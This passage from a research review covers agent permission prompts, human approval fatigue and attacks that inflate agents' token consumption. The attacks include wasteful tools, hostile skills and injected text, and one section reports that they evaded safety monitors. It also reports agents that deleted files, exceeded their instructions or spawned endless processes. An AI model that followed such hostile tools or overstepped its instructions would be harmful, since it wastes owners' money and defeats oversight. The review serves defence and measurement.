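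No participant made the right choice for every item, and only 18.7 per cent did so for at least nine items in ten. Ninety-seven per cent shared something unnecessary at least once. Participants also withheld necessary information, such as a Social Security number in 46 per cent of the cases where the task required it.

Explaining the task better would prevent only some of these mistakes. Participants shared 78 per cent of the items they wrongly believed the task needed, but they also shared 38 per cent of the items they correctly recognised as unnecessary.

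All these decisions were hypothetical, and participants may have been less careful because their real bank details weren't at risk. But Wu and colleagues asked their participants about privacy beforehand and warned them that the assistant might request too much, which probably made them more careful than usual.

### How often developers say yes

Most figures on real approvals come from companies that sell coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93 per cent.

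A high approval rate doesn't prove users are careless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 per cent. Claude Code users do reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, although many probably do so because the plan is poor rather than unsafe.

The approval rate also excludes calls for which the host showed no prompt. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point turned prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for operating-system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off.

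*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how developers describe their own habits, based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Since people tend to overstate their diligence, the true share of careful readers may be lower. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

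*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to the harm in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involve both). For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Like other incident reports, these can't show how often unattended approval goes wrong.

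### One dangerous request among many harmless ones

Anthropic measured attention directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them its purpose. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

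The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence so far of prompt fatigue among people using agents. However, fatigue explains only part of the problem, because more than four fifths of the testers who saw a dangerous command early approved it. The decline may also partly reflect differences between testers, if those who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

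The testers made real choices, but they worked on code that wasn't theirs, and approving the command had no consequences. A developer working on a company's live database might be more alert. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to justify replacing most approval prompts with its automatic check.

### What the request tells the user

A permission prompt can also be hard to judge because it describes only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Hostile text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

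Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval screen, 20 to each. Each volunteer acted as the reviewer for 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact inputs added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
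| User's original restriction and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The summary performed an estimated 7.9 percentage points better than the log, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also took twice as long as with the short description and refused more of the harmless requests.

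People caught far more unsafe requests in this study than in Anthropic's. One likely reason is that half the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to be suspicious. In ordinary use, a reviewer may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one. Anthropic's testers also saw harmless requests before a dangerous one, though fewer of them.

### In advance or at the moment of use

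Asking for permission at installation interrupts the user only once, but the user has to decide without knowing what the program will do. As Wu and colleagues point out, phone platforms have largely moved to asking when an app first needs a resource. That works for phones because an app needs only a few resources, such as the camera or location. An agent may need many pieces of data for one request, so asking about each one would interrupt the user constantly.

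*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared deciding permissions in advance with deciding at the moment of use. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action, and another reviewed only the actions that a language model referred to them. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

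| Design | Prompts per person | Total time | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 40% |
| A model refers some actions to the user | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 46% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 60% |

The standing rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Only the difference from approving every action remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan's design can't show why people with rules approved more, and nobody asked them. They may have assumed that an action had already passed some check.

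Firm rules worked better for private information, where a "never" rule would have blocked both unrequested actions without stopping any required one, yet only 10 of 35 participants chose it. In other categories, "never" rules blocked a total of 11 required actions. When prompted, participants also approved 24 of the 56 unrequested actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take.

The scripted day lasted about eleven minutes, including questionnaires, and nobody could lose money or data. Some unrequested actions were nearly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and most participants allowed that call under every design.

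### Every call or only the irreversible ones

None of these experiments directly compares asking about every call with asking only about irreversible ones, but the times Hossain and colleagues measured allow a rough estimate of how long each would take. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls a day, 5 of them irreversible. Asking about all 100 with the short prompt, at 16.3 seconds each, takes about 27 minutes. Asking only about the 5, with the consequence summary, takes less than 3 minutes. Asking less often therefore leaves the owner time for a much more informative prompt.

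In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 per cent of developers also said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. But greater attention doesn't guarantee a good decision. In Yan's study, 35 per cent of participants who approved every action allowed the agent to permanently delete an old timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

The host also has to classify the calls correctly. Leaks can't be undone, so "irreversible" has to cover disclosure as well as deletions and payments. Otherwise, the host will never ask about the two private reads in Yan's study.

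A host can also reduce interruptions by asking the user to approve a plan once and then letting the agent carry it out. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, describe this approach and note that plans and previews of file changes give users more information than the single line of code in most prompts. Approving a plan once is safe only if the host stops the agent when it departs from the plan.

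### Letting software predict the answer

Wu and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a participant would share an item, based on the participant's earlier decisions and self-description and the choices of similar participants. In a test on 7,563 decisions from 181 people, it was correct 85.1 per cent of the time.

Of those decisions, 69 per cent were to share. At that rate, the user would allow about 693 of 1,000 requests and refuse about 307. If the program decided every request without asking the user, it would wrongly share about 47 items and wrongly withhold about 103. If it decided only when it was most confident, it would handle 259 requests with 94.4 per cent accuracy, making about 15 mistakes, and the user would have to answer the other 741.

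Wu and colleagues' program was less accurate for new users. Without any earlier decisions, its accuracy was 66.9 per cent, slightly below the 69 per cent that always sharing would achieve. However, always sharing would disclose everything that users wanted to withhold, whereas the program disclosed about 31 per cent of it. Decisions from one to four earlier requests raised the program's accuracy to 77.7 per cent.

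The test included only "always" and "never" answers, so it left out the cases in which people wanted the assistant to ask again, which may be the hardest to predict. Accuracy meant agreement with the user, and participants often shared data that the task didn't need. A program that predicted their answers perfectly would therefore grant the same unnecessary access. Applying such predictions only within limits that ordinary code enforces would be safer.

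Anthropic's automatic check uses a language model to judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it, rather than to predict whether that particular user would approve it. In an earlier test, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees. It missed about nine (17 per cent) of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic acknowledged that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

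Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. But users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

### What nobody has measured yet

There is still little published work on agents. The controlled studies used invented tasks or test environments, and data from real use rarely show which approvals were mistakes. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled how asking about more actions could first improve protection and then weaken it as the reviewer tires. The reviewer was simulated, and Turan names a study with real people as the obvious next step. Such a study would need to randomly assign people to different numbers of prompts, follow them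 for weeks and plant harmless test requests in their ordinary work.

The studies also included no administrators, only end users, developers and paid testers. In a large company, an administrator may set permissions for thousands of employees, so one mistake affects all of them. None of the experiments asked people to raise an agent's budget. Users may find a request for another $5 easier to judge than a line of code, or they may approve repeated small increases just as automatically.

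## Experiments on how far tool calls inflate consumption

A user who approves one search can't tell how many more searches its result will lead to. To measure how much an agent can waste this way, researchers have attached deliberately wasteful tools to agents and recorded how much the agents consumed. They usually report an amplification factor, which is consumption in the attacked run divided by a baseline. Each study chose its own baseline, so the factors differ far more than what the attacked runs cost.

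### Sixty thousand tokens for a short answer

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave six models 464 simple requests, each needing one tool, from the ToolBench and BFCL benchmarks. They then replaced each tool with a wasteful version that returned the normal result only after the agent had called it several times, writing a very long input each time.

The models normally wrote an average of 87 to 1,298 tokens per request, depending on the model and benchmark. With the wasteful tools, they wrote 57,255 to 90,298. The table shows the highest and lowest factors of increase and two in between.

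| Model and benchmark | Normal output | Output with the wasteful tool | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 |
| Seed-32B, BFCL | 950 | 90,298 | 95 |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 |

Mistral Large has the highest factor, 658, because its normal answers were so short. Its output under attack, 57,255 tokens, was the lowest in the study. At the price assumed earlier of $10 per million output tokens, the attacked requests would cost between 57 and 90 cents each, and the normal ones about a cent or less.

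Most answers were still correct with the wasteful tools. Llama 3.3 solved 98.1 per cent of the ToolBench tasks without them, and with them it both made the long calls and solved the task in 96.2 per cent of cases. The gap was wider for other models, up to 19 percentage points. Some of that gap may come from tasks that agents solved without making the long calls, which this measure counts as failures of the attack.

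An attack that inflates a single response can't exceed the maximum output length, which was 16,384 tokens in these tests. Zhou and colleagues ran an older attack of this kind for comparison, and it produced at most about 13,000 tokens. A chain of tool calls can reach the maximum again at every step.

### Energy, memory and other users' work

Zhou and colleagues ran the models on their own machine, so they could also measure the attack's effect on the hardware. Energy use rose by a factor of roughly 100 to 560. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 on ToolBench, it rose from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours. At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, even the higher amount would cost less than 50 cents. The greater loss is the time that expensive hardware spends on useless work.

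The attacks also used much more memory. While a model works on a request, the graphics processors store intermediate results for all the text so far in the key-value cache. With 25 requests running at once, normal runs typically filled less than 1 per cent of this cache at their peak, while attacked runs filled between 35 and 74 per cent. A machine with a nearly full cache has to make new requests wait.

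Zhou and colleagues also ran an ordinary workload on the same machine during the attack. The workload slowed by about half on average, and by 66 per cent in the worst case. Its users may have no hostile tool attached to their own agents, so budgets on those agents would not help. Only the operator of the shared machine can protect them, for instance by limiting how much of the cache one customer may occupy.

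### Fourteen thousand times the first input

Zhang and colleagues, whose cost formula appears earlier, measured the model's input rather than its output. They made 243 runs with six model families, including normal sessions for comparison. Each attacked session began with a message of 2 to 10 tokens, after which a hostile tool returned bulky, plausible results that encouraged further calls. They calculated inflation by dividing the whole session's input by the input of its first call, and the highest ratio was 14,293.

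Normal sessions usually score well above 1 on this measure too, because of the rereading described earlier.

| Model | Normal sessions, median factor | Simplest attack, median factor | Highest factor under any of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 24 | 4,337 | 14,293 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 5,778 | 11,116 |
| Nemotron 120B | 55 | 3,600 | 5,750 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 40 | 2,437 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1 | 834 | 1,461 |
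| GPT-4o mini | 35 | 107 | 402 |

On Mistral Large, the median for the simplest attack is about 180 times the normal median. On GPT-4o mini it is three times the normal median, and on Llama 3.3 it is slightly below normal because all nine attacked runs ended within two turns. The models seem to differ mainly in how many turns they ran. Across 24 combinations of model and attack, the average number of turns correlated with the average inflation factor at 0.79.

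Results also varied widely between runs of the same attack. In one set of eleven runs on Llama 3.3, the median factor was 1, so at least six runs stopped after a single model call, but another run reached 2,437. An owner who tried that tool two or three times could easily conclude that it was harmless.

### The same attacks in dollars

Zhang and colleagues could calculate the cost of only 78 of 256 sessions (the 243 runs plus 13 more), because the others had no listed price above zero. Of those 78, 69 were attacked and 9 were normal. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, the most expensive normal one cost $0.025, and 51 of the 69 attacked sessions cost more than $0.10. The median attacked session cost $0.72, about 50 times the normal median of $0.014. That increase is serious but far less than 14,293 times.

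Even the factor of 50 depends on which normal sessions are chosen, and nine is a small number. In a separate test on two models, Zhang and colleagues matched the attacked and normal sessions so that both made four tool calls. The attacked sessions then consumed between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as the normal ones, but 16 to 37 times as much as their own first input. The matched comparison suggests that most of the extra consumption in the longer tests came from the additional calls the agents made, and much less from the size of each result.

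The savings from caching also depend on the provider. In the matched test, caching halved the total cost on Mistral's service but saved only 0.9 per cent on Groq's, where 2 per cent of the input qualified for the discount.

### A wasteful skill in a working agent

*Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a hostile skill on OpenClaw, the open-source agent that deleted Summer Yue's messages. The test used a complete installation with its usual tools, and commercial models at commercial prices. The skill made the agent go through several rounds of supposed verification before giving it a harmless result, such as news headlines. The table compares a normal request with the most demanding version of the skill.

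| Model | Input tokens | Cost of one request | Cost factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 → 218,697 | $0.019 → $0.286 | 14.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 → 310,394 | $0.187 → $1.011 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 → 154,844 | $0.008 → $0.023 | 2.9 |

Across three versions of the skill, input rose by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4. Gemini had the highest factor, but Claude's request cost a dollar, more than three times as much as Gemini's, and failed to return the expected result.

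The costs are upper bounds because Dong and colleagues charged cached text at full price. About 91 per cent of Gemini's input under attack came from the cache. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, as assumed earlier, Gemini's 218,697 tokens cost as much as about 40,000 uncached tokens.

The agents wrote at most 5,333 tokens, far fewer than in the simulated tests by Zhou and colleagues. One reason is that OpenClaw agents can run programs. DeepSeek soon wrote a script to produce the long inputs that the skill required, and Gemini switched to a script after writing some of the inputs itself. This saved output tokens, but the model still had to process the conversation again in each further round. Dong and colleagues conclude that scripting weakens the attack but does not stop it.

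OpenClaw also adds the instructions of every enabled skill to every model call, so even a normal request includes a lot of text. This raises the baseline, so an owner with many skills installed would have a higher bill every day but see a smaller factor for the same amount of waste.

### Delays and endless background work

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much hostile text slowed agents that shopped online, handled email or carried out tasks on a computer. The text led the agent to a web page containing a long problem, which it reasoned about before returning to its task. With Llama 3.1 70B, a task that normally took 30 to 38 seconds took 325 to 360 seconds, and the agent wrote about ten times as much visible reasoning, with no drop in accuracy.

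Suppose a company's server can run eight such agents at once. It completes 960 tasks an hour if each takes 30 seconds, but only about 89 if each takes 325 seconds, so customers would probably notice the delay before anyone noticed the higher bill.

The figures cover only attempts in which the agent opened the page. With ordinary access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, Li and colleagues got the agent to open it in 39 to 58 per cent of attempts. With full access to a model's internals, which an attacker has only for openly published models, they succeeded in 89 to 95 per cent. Finding a working text for GPT-3.5 Turbo took about 4,300 calls and cost nearly $10, more than the victim would lose in most of the single sessions described above. An attacker would have to reuse the text many times to cause losses greater than that cost.

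Agents can also waste resources without a hostile tool. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a live deployment of agents with access to email, files and the chat service Discord. Some got stuck in conversations that used up resources. The agents also readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition, which turned short tasks into ones that never finished. Like the servers rented in the DN42 case, such a process keeps running after the model has stopped, so it needs its own time limit.

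### Why the factors cannot be compared

| Study | What it counts | What it divides by | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Tokens the model writes | A normal run of the same requests | 66 to 658 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tokens the model reads | The first input of the same session | Up to 14,293 |
| Dong and colleagues | Tokens the model reads | A comparable normal request | 2.7 to 16.4 |
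| Li and colleagues | Visible reasoning tokens | A run without the attack | 5.1 to 10.8 |

The two studies in this table count different things, which providers price differently. Their baselines differ even more, since one is a whole completed task and the other is the input of a single call, which may be very short. The table therefore doesn't show that the second attack is about twenty times as bad as the first.

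A session with a small factor can cost more than one with a large factor. Suppose the first input is 10 tokens long and the session reaches the record factor of 14,293. The model reads 142,930 tokens, which cost 29 cents at $2 per million, or 2 cents at $0.15 per million, the list price that Zhang and colleagues use for Mistral Small 4. If another session starts with a 50,000-token contract and the model reads it six times, the factor is only 6, but the 300,000 tokens cost the owner 60 cents at the higher price.

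The 29 cents add up over many sessions. Ten such sessions a day cost about $86 in a 30-day month, which a company might never notice. A customer-service agent that runs 1,000 a day would cost its owner $286 a day, or nearly $8,600 a month. At the lower price, the same number of sessions costs about $640 a month. A hostile tool attached to a busy agent affects every session that calls it, so the attacker doesn't need to send a thousand messages.

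The factor also depends on the length of the normal task. In the case with the highest factor in *Beyond Max Tokens*, the attack added about 57,000 output tokens to an 87-token task. If it added the same number to a task that normally needs 20,000, the factor would be 3.9, but the owner would lose just as much money.

An owner would learn more from the extra dollars per session multiplied by the number of sessions. The studies differ much less by that measure. At the prices used above, the attacked sessions in the first three studies mostly cost between a few cents and a dollar, and the most expensive cost $3.40.

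### Simulated tools, short tasks and older models

Zhou and colleagues used a simulated agent whose tools returned fixed placeholder answers. This let them repeat each test under equal conditions but left out the cost of running real tools. The bill would be higher if each call also triggered a paid search or a large database query. It could also be lower in a working agent, since the agent might write a script, as in OpenClaw, or the user might interrupt it.

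The tasks in these experiments each needed one tool and one request, so they were much simpler than an afternoon of programming. A long task gives a hostile tool more chances to act and makes each reread use more tokens. It also normally uses more tokens overall, so the waste is harder to spot.

Many of the tested models are now old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash in *OTora* and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 in the larger studies. Newer models may be better at recognising pointless repetition, but they may also be more persistent. GPT-4o had far higher inflation factors than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and the two larger models in *OTora* slowed down more than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Zhang and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which models that were better at using tools were sometimes less robust to attacks through them. Owners therefore can't assume that upgrading the model will solve the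 problem.

### Why a correct answer hides the waste

Many safeguards for agents react to signs of failure, such as an invalid action, a refusal, a forbidden output or a departure from the user's goal. Li and colleagues point out that an agent that reasons for five minutes and then buys the right product shows none of these signs. The user has no reason to complain about the purchase, and a developer who checks only whether tasks succeed will count the session as a success.

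Zhou and colleagues tested whether several monitors could detect the attack. One had the model judge whether its own behaviour looked suspicious, and two others were separate models that judged the safety of the whole exchange. Each flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the attacked runs, though the same monitors often flagged the older attack, which distracts the model with an irrelevant problem. The wasteful tool calls looked like a required part of the task and contained nothing unsafe. A filter for unusual text did no better, because the tool's messages looked like normal tool descriptions.

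Reviewing a tool before installation can miss the problem for a similar reason. *OverServe* (2026) has a language model review the source code of outside tools. The model is told to approve code that would terminate and does what its documentation promises, and to treat it as normal for a tool to suggest using other tools and then checking again. This is reasonable because many legitimate tools work this way, but two tools that each pass such a review could still send an agent back and forth between them.

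How much the user can see depends on the interface. According to Dong and colleagues, a chat window may show every repeated call, while a terminal may replace them with a short progress message. A scheduled job may show nothing until someone reads the logs. In one attacked run, Gemini made nine extra model calls and six extra tool calls, and took 56 seconds longer. A user waiting for a headline would probably notice that delay, but no one would be waiting for a job that runs overnight.

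The host's own counters give a better signal, because any program with a baseline for the task's normal usage can easily detect a jump from 87 to 57,255 tokens. Smaller increases are harder to judge. A tenfold rise in reasoning might come from an attack or just a difficult request, and consumption in Zhang and colleagues' matched sessions barely differed from normal.

A hard cap can be enforced without distinguishing these cases. Zhou and colleagues found that limiting the tokens or tool calls in a session held down the worst-case cost. But most models still finished the task while wasting much of what the limit allowed, so an attacker can still cause a lot of waste under a generous cap.

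## Experiments on quotas that stop waste and let work finish

A cap low enough to stop a wasteful tool early may also stop a long but legitimate task. A test of a quota therefore has to measure both how much an attack or fault can still consume and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes. Measuring consumption alone would give a perfect score to a host that refused every call and so completed no tasks.

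### Four limits on a session

Zhang and colleagues developed attacks that raised a session's input to as much as 14,293 times that of its first call. They also built a defence that runs in the host and checks four limits before each model call. The table shows the middle of their three settings. A turn is one model call plus the tool calls it requests.

| Limit | Middle setting | What it catches |
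|---|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 tokens in a turn, 50,000 in a session | Input that is already too long |
| Growth between calls | 10,000 tokens, or more than both 2,000 tokens and three times the first input | A sudden bulky result |
| Number and depth of calls | 15 calls in all, 3 in one turn, 5 tool-using turns in a row | Many small calls |
| Money | $0.10 | Long answers, and whatever the other limits miss |

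They replayed 41 recorded multi-turn attacks against these limits. Every attack exceeded a limit at every setting, so the host would have cut it off. The growth rule was triggered first in 40 cases. The simplest attack cost 2.2 cents with that rule and 15.1 cents without it, when another limit stopped the attack. An attack spread over several tools cost 12.8 cents with or without the rule.

Recorded sessions can't adapt to a defence, so Zhang and colleagues also constructed six sessions that stayed just under the growth limit. One added 9,999 tokens at each step and reached the prompt limit on the third turn. The most expensive session cost 10.5 cents, so an attacker who knows the settings can still run up roughly $105 a day in charges on an agent that runs 1,000 sessions daily.

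The growth rule misfired in 2 of 1,050 normal runs. Both began with a very short input, so modest growth looked large. A plain ceiling of 20,000 tokens never misfired and stopped one recording of each of the six kinds of attack. But it let through 26 per cent of an attack on average, compared with 5 per cent for a growth rule adjusted to reduce false alarms.

These normal runs averaged about three turns, so they hardly tested the limit of five tool-using turns in a row. When Zhang and colleagues tried 60 runs of longer workflows, with 8 to 12 steps each, that limit stopped every run at the sixth turn. The settings that contained every recorded attack would have made the agent useless for these workflows.

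Zhang and colleagues then changed the depth rule so that a session could continue past five turns if its input was growing normally. The host still stopped all 41 attacks, and 53 of the 60 long runs now finished. The money limit stopped the other seven. Because they used these 60 runs to design the new rule, it may do less well on other workflows.

Replays also don't test whether the limits can act in time. In 25 live attacks, the limits stopped 23 sessions before the next model call, and a provider's own cap on request size stopped the other two. In a separate live test with MCP tools, the host blocked all 10 attacks and completed all 20 ordinary tasks, though each task had only four steps.

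### A budget that grows with verified progress

The seven long runs that hit the money limit had no problem other than costing more than $0.10. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a budget that started at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 after the seventh of a task's ten milestones and to $0.16 after the tenth, when only the final answer remained. The host checked each milestone itself, so claims of progress from the model or a tool could not raise the budget.

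They ran 24 new tasks under each budget with the model Mistral Small 4, and turned the other three limits off.

| | Fixed $0.10 | Rising to $0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Stopped by the budget before completion | 9 | 0 |
| Failed because of a tool | 2 | 2 |
| Average cost per session | $0.099 | $0.113 |

The rising budget cost more per session than the fixed cap but less per completed task, about 12 cents instead of 18, because the fixed cap stopped nine tasks near the end, after money had already been spent on them.

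The comparison doesn't establish how much of the gain came from checking progress, because the rising budget also allowed up to 60 per cent more spending. A fixed cap of $0.16 might have let just as many tasks finish, but no group had one. The argument for checking milestones is that an attack that keeps the task from advancing can spend at most $0.10, whereas under the fixed cap it could spend the full $0.16. None of the 24 tasks contained an attack, so the experiment didn't test this advantage.

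The fixed cap was also very close to what the tasks normally cost. Under it, 9 of 12 tasks finished when they ran second, with part of their text already in the provider's cache, but only 4 of 12 finished when they ran first. Under the rising budget, 11 of 12 finished in either position. A cap this tight can make success depend on whether the provider still has text cached from an earlier run.

Some tasks also lack clear milestones. A host can check whether an agent has retrieved the seventh of ten records, but someone investigating an unexplained fault may not know the steps in advance.

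### Summarising old results or deleting them

A host can make the same budget last longer by shortening what the model rereads. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping earlier tool results in full, deleting them, and replacing them with short lists of facts. Ordinary code generated these lists, so they needed no extra model call. The table covers 12 tasks in which every step returned a record that the final answer required.

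| Provider | Facts kept as a summary | Earlier results deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | 11 of 12 completed | 2 of 12 completed |
| Mistral | 10 of 12 completed | 2 of 12 completed |

Keeping everything was no more reliable than summarising, and it cost about 30 per cent more. Deleting old records did badly partly because the tasks were designed to need them. In another set of 12 tasks, each new result repeated the facts so far, and at least 10 tasks succeeded on each provider after deletion. The developer therefore needs to know whether a tool's later results repeat the facts in its earlier ones.

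The savings were typically only about a hundredth of a cent per session, because the sessions were short and the models cheap. They would matter more in a session of fifty calls. The code that extracts the facts is easy to write for a tool that returns a supplier, a date and an amount in labelled fields, but much harder to write for a web page, where the relevant sentence could be anywhere.

### Reserving before the call or charging afterwards

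The money limit above lets the call that crosses it go ahead. Khan tested the effect of reserving the cost before each call, using a retry loop from the incident catalogue, Claude Sonnet 4 and a cap of two cents, with 30 runs for each method. Khan's library, which reserves the cost first, never went over the cap, while five other controls went over it in every run.

Only two of those five tracked spending. They added up the cost after each call returned, so each let through one call too many. The other three were the step limits built into the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. In a similar test with a cap of about half a cent, step limits let spending reach almost 14 times the cap. This happened because they count only steps, and some models write much more per step than others.

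The 30 runs of each method were nearly identical because the model ran without random sampling, so they provide little more evidence than one run of each. Another 160 runs with varying amounts of randomness are better evidence, and in those reservation never exceeded the cap or refused a call by mistake. A four-line Python counter that reserved costs in the same way did equally well with a single agent, so the benefit comes from reserving and not from the library.

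A cap can prevent overspending but also keep any work from getting done. When Khan set a cap of $0.0054 with Claude Haiku 4.5, the library refused the first call in all 30 runs, so it recorded no overspending and completed no work.

A live test with Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, shows more clearly how cautious reservations block work that the budget could cover. Khan gave an agent 40 small tasks and a cap of five cents. It completed 22 and refused 18, spending 4.04 cents. At the average of about 0.18 cents per task, the remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for five more. But the library reserved about one cent for each call, 5.6 times the actual cost, so another call would have exceeded the cap.

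The library's default method typically reserves four to six times the actual cost, which can tie up a lot of money for an owner who pays the provider in advance. In Khan's example, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each has to set aside $3,000 to cover $500 of use. The margin is hard to cut because a request's length in bytes is a poor guide to its token count. For requests with complicated tool descriptions, the raw estimate was too low by a factor of up to 1.88, which uses up most of the default safety factor of 2.

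### Three agents and one small budget

Khan reproduced the race between parallel agents, in which three agents together overspent a shared budget by 15 per cent, and included versions that prevent it. Each agent needed a call that cost $0.00023, and the safe versions reserved $0.00031 for each call.

| How the agents share the budget | Budget | Agents that could make their call | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
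| Shared, with no lock | $0.0006 | 3 of 3 | $0.00069 |
| Shared, with a lock and reservations | $0.0006 | 1 of 3 | $0.00023 |
| Split into three equal parts | $0.0006 | 0 of 3 | Nothing |
| Split into three equal parts | $0.0010 | 3 of 3 | $0.00069 |

All the safe versions stayed within the budget in every trial, but they allowed anywhere from none to all of the work. With a lock, the second agent failed because two reservations total $0.00062, just over the budget. If it had waited for the first agent's refund, $0.00037 would have been left, enough for its reservation. A host that makes agents wait for refunds can therefore complete more work on a small budget than one that refuses them immediately. Splitting the budget did worst here because each part was smaller than a single reservation.

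### Why hidden reasoning escapes

A limit on output length doesn't cover a model's hidden reasoning. Suppose the host reserves four cents for 4,000 output tokens at $10 per million, and the model first writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning. The provider charges 30 cents for the reasoning alone, and the host learns this only from the usage report, after the money is spent.

The host could also reserve an allowance for reasoning, but the right amount varies with the model and the task. Khan reports that first attempts at setting it were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. The results of Khan's reservation tests therefore don't apply to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series, Claude with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1.

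### A one-time budget for each subtask

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, combine reservation with verified progress, and add a way to continue after a budget runs out. Their system handles a task as follows:

1. **Divide the task.** Before the agent starts, the host loads a fixed plan of subtasks, each with its permitted tools and a test of completion. The agent can choose how to do a subtask but can't add new ones, since each would bring a new budget.
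2. **Release one budget.** A subtask receives its budget when the subtasks it depends on are complete. It receives this only once, so restarting, renaming or replanning it brings no more.
3. **Meter every call.** All model and tool calls go through a gateway, which reserves tokens before each call and checks the result before the agent sees it. Separate limits cover the time and result size of tool calls that use no tokens themselves.
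4. **Check the outcome.** The host looks in the business's own records to see whether, say, the order has really been cancelled. The agent's statement that it has finished counts for nothing.
5. **Pass on the essentials.** The next subtask receives a short list of facts and remaining duties instead of the whole conversation.
6. **Recover from a separate pool.** If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck in a loop, the host may try to resume it with tokens from a recovery pool. In the tests, the pool held 10 per cent of the total budget and allowed three attempts for the whole task.

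Nothing can refill the recovery pool. If interruptions released more resources from the ordinary budget, an attacker could keep causing them to obtain more. Before resuming, the host checks which actions have already taken effect so that it doesn't, for example, issue the same refund twice. It also rebuilds the conversation without the results it has withheld.

Ordinary runs on training tasks determine the size of a subtask's budget, which has to cover reservations as well as actual use. Suppose a subtask makes three calls that use 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 tokens, and the host has to reserve 20,000, 21,000 and 22,000 for them. The calls use 18,000 tokens in total. But before the third call, the subtask has already used 11,000 and the host has to reserve another 22,000, so the subtask needs a budget of at least 33,000 to finish.

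The host estimates a high but normal value of this need, *Y*, from the training runs. With *q* as the reservation for the subtask's first call, the budget is

*B* = 1.02 × max(*Y*, *q*),

rounded up to a whole token. The factor 1.02 is a small safety margin.

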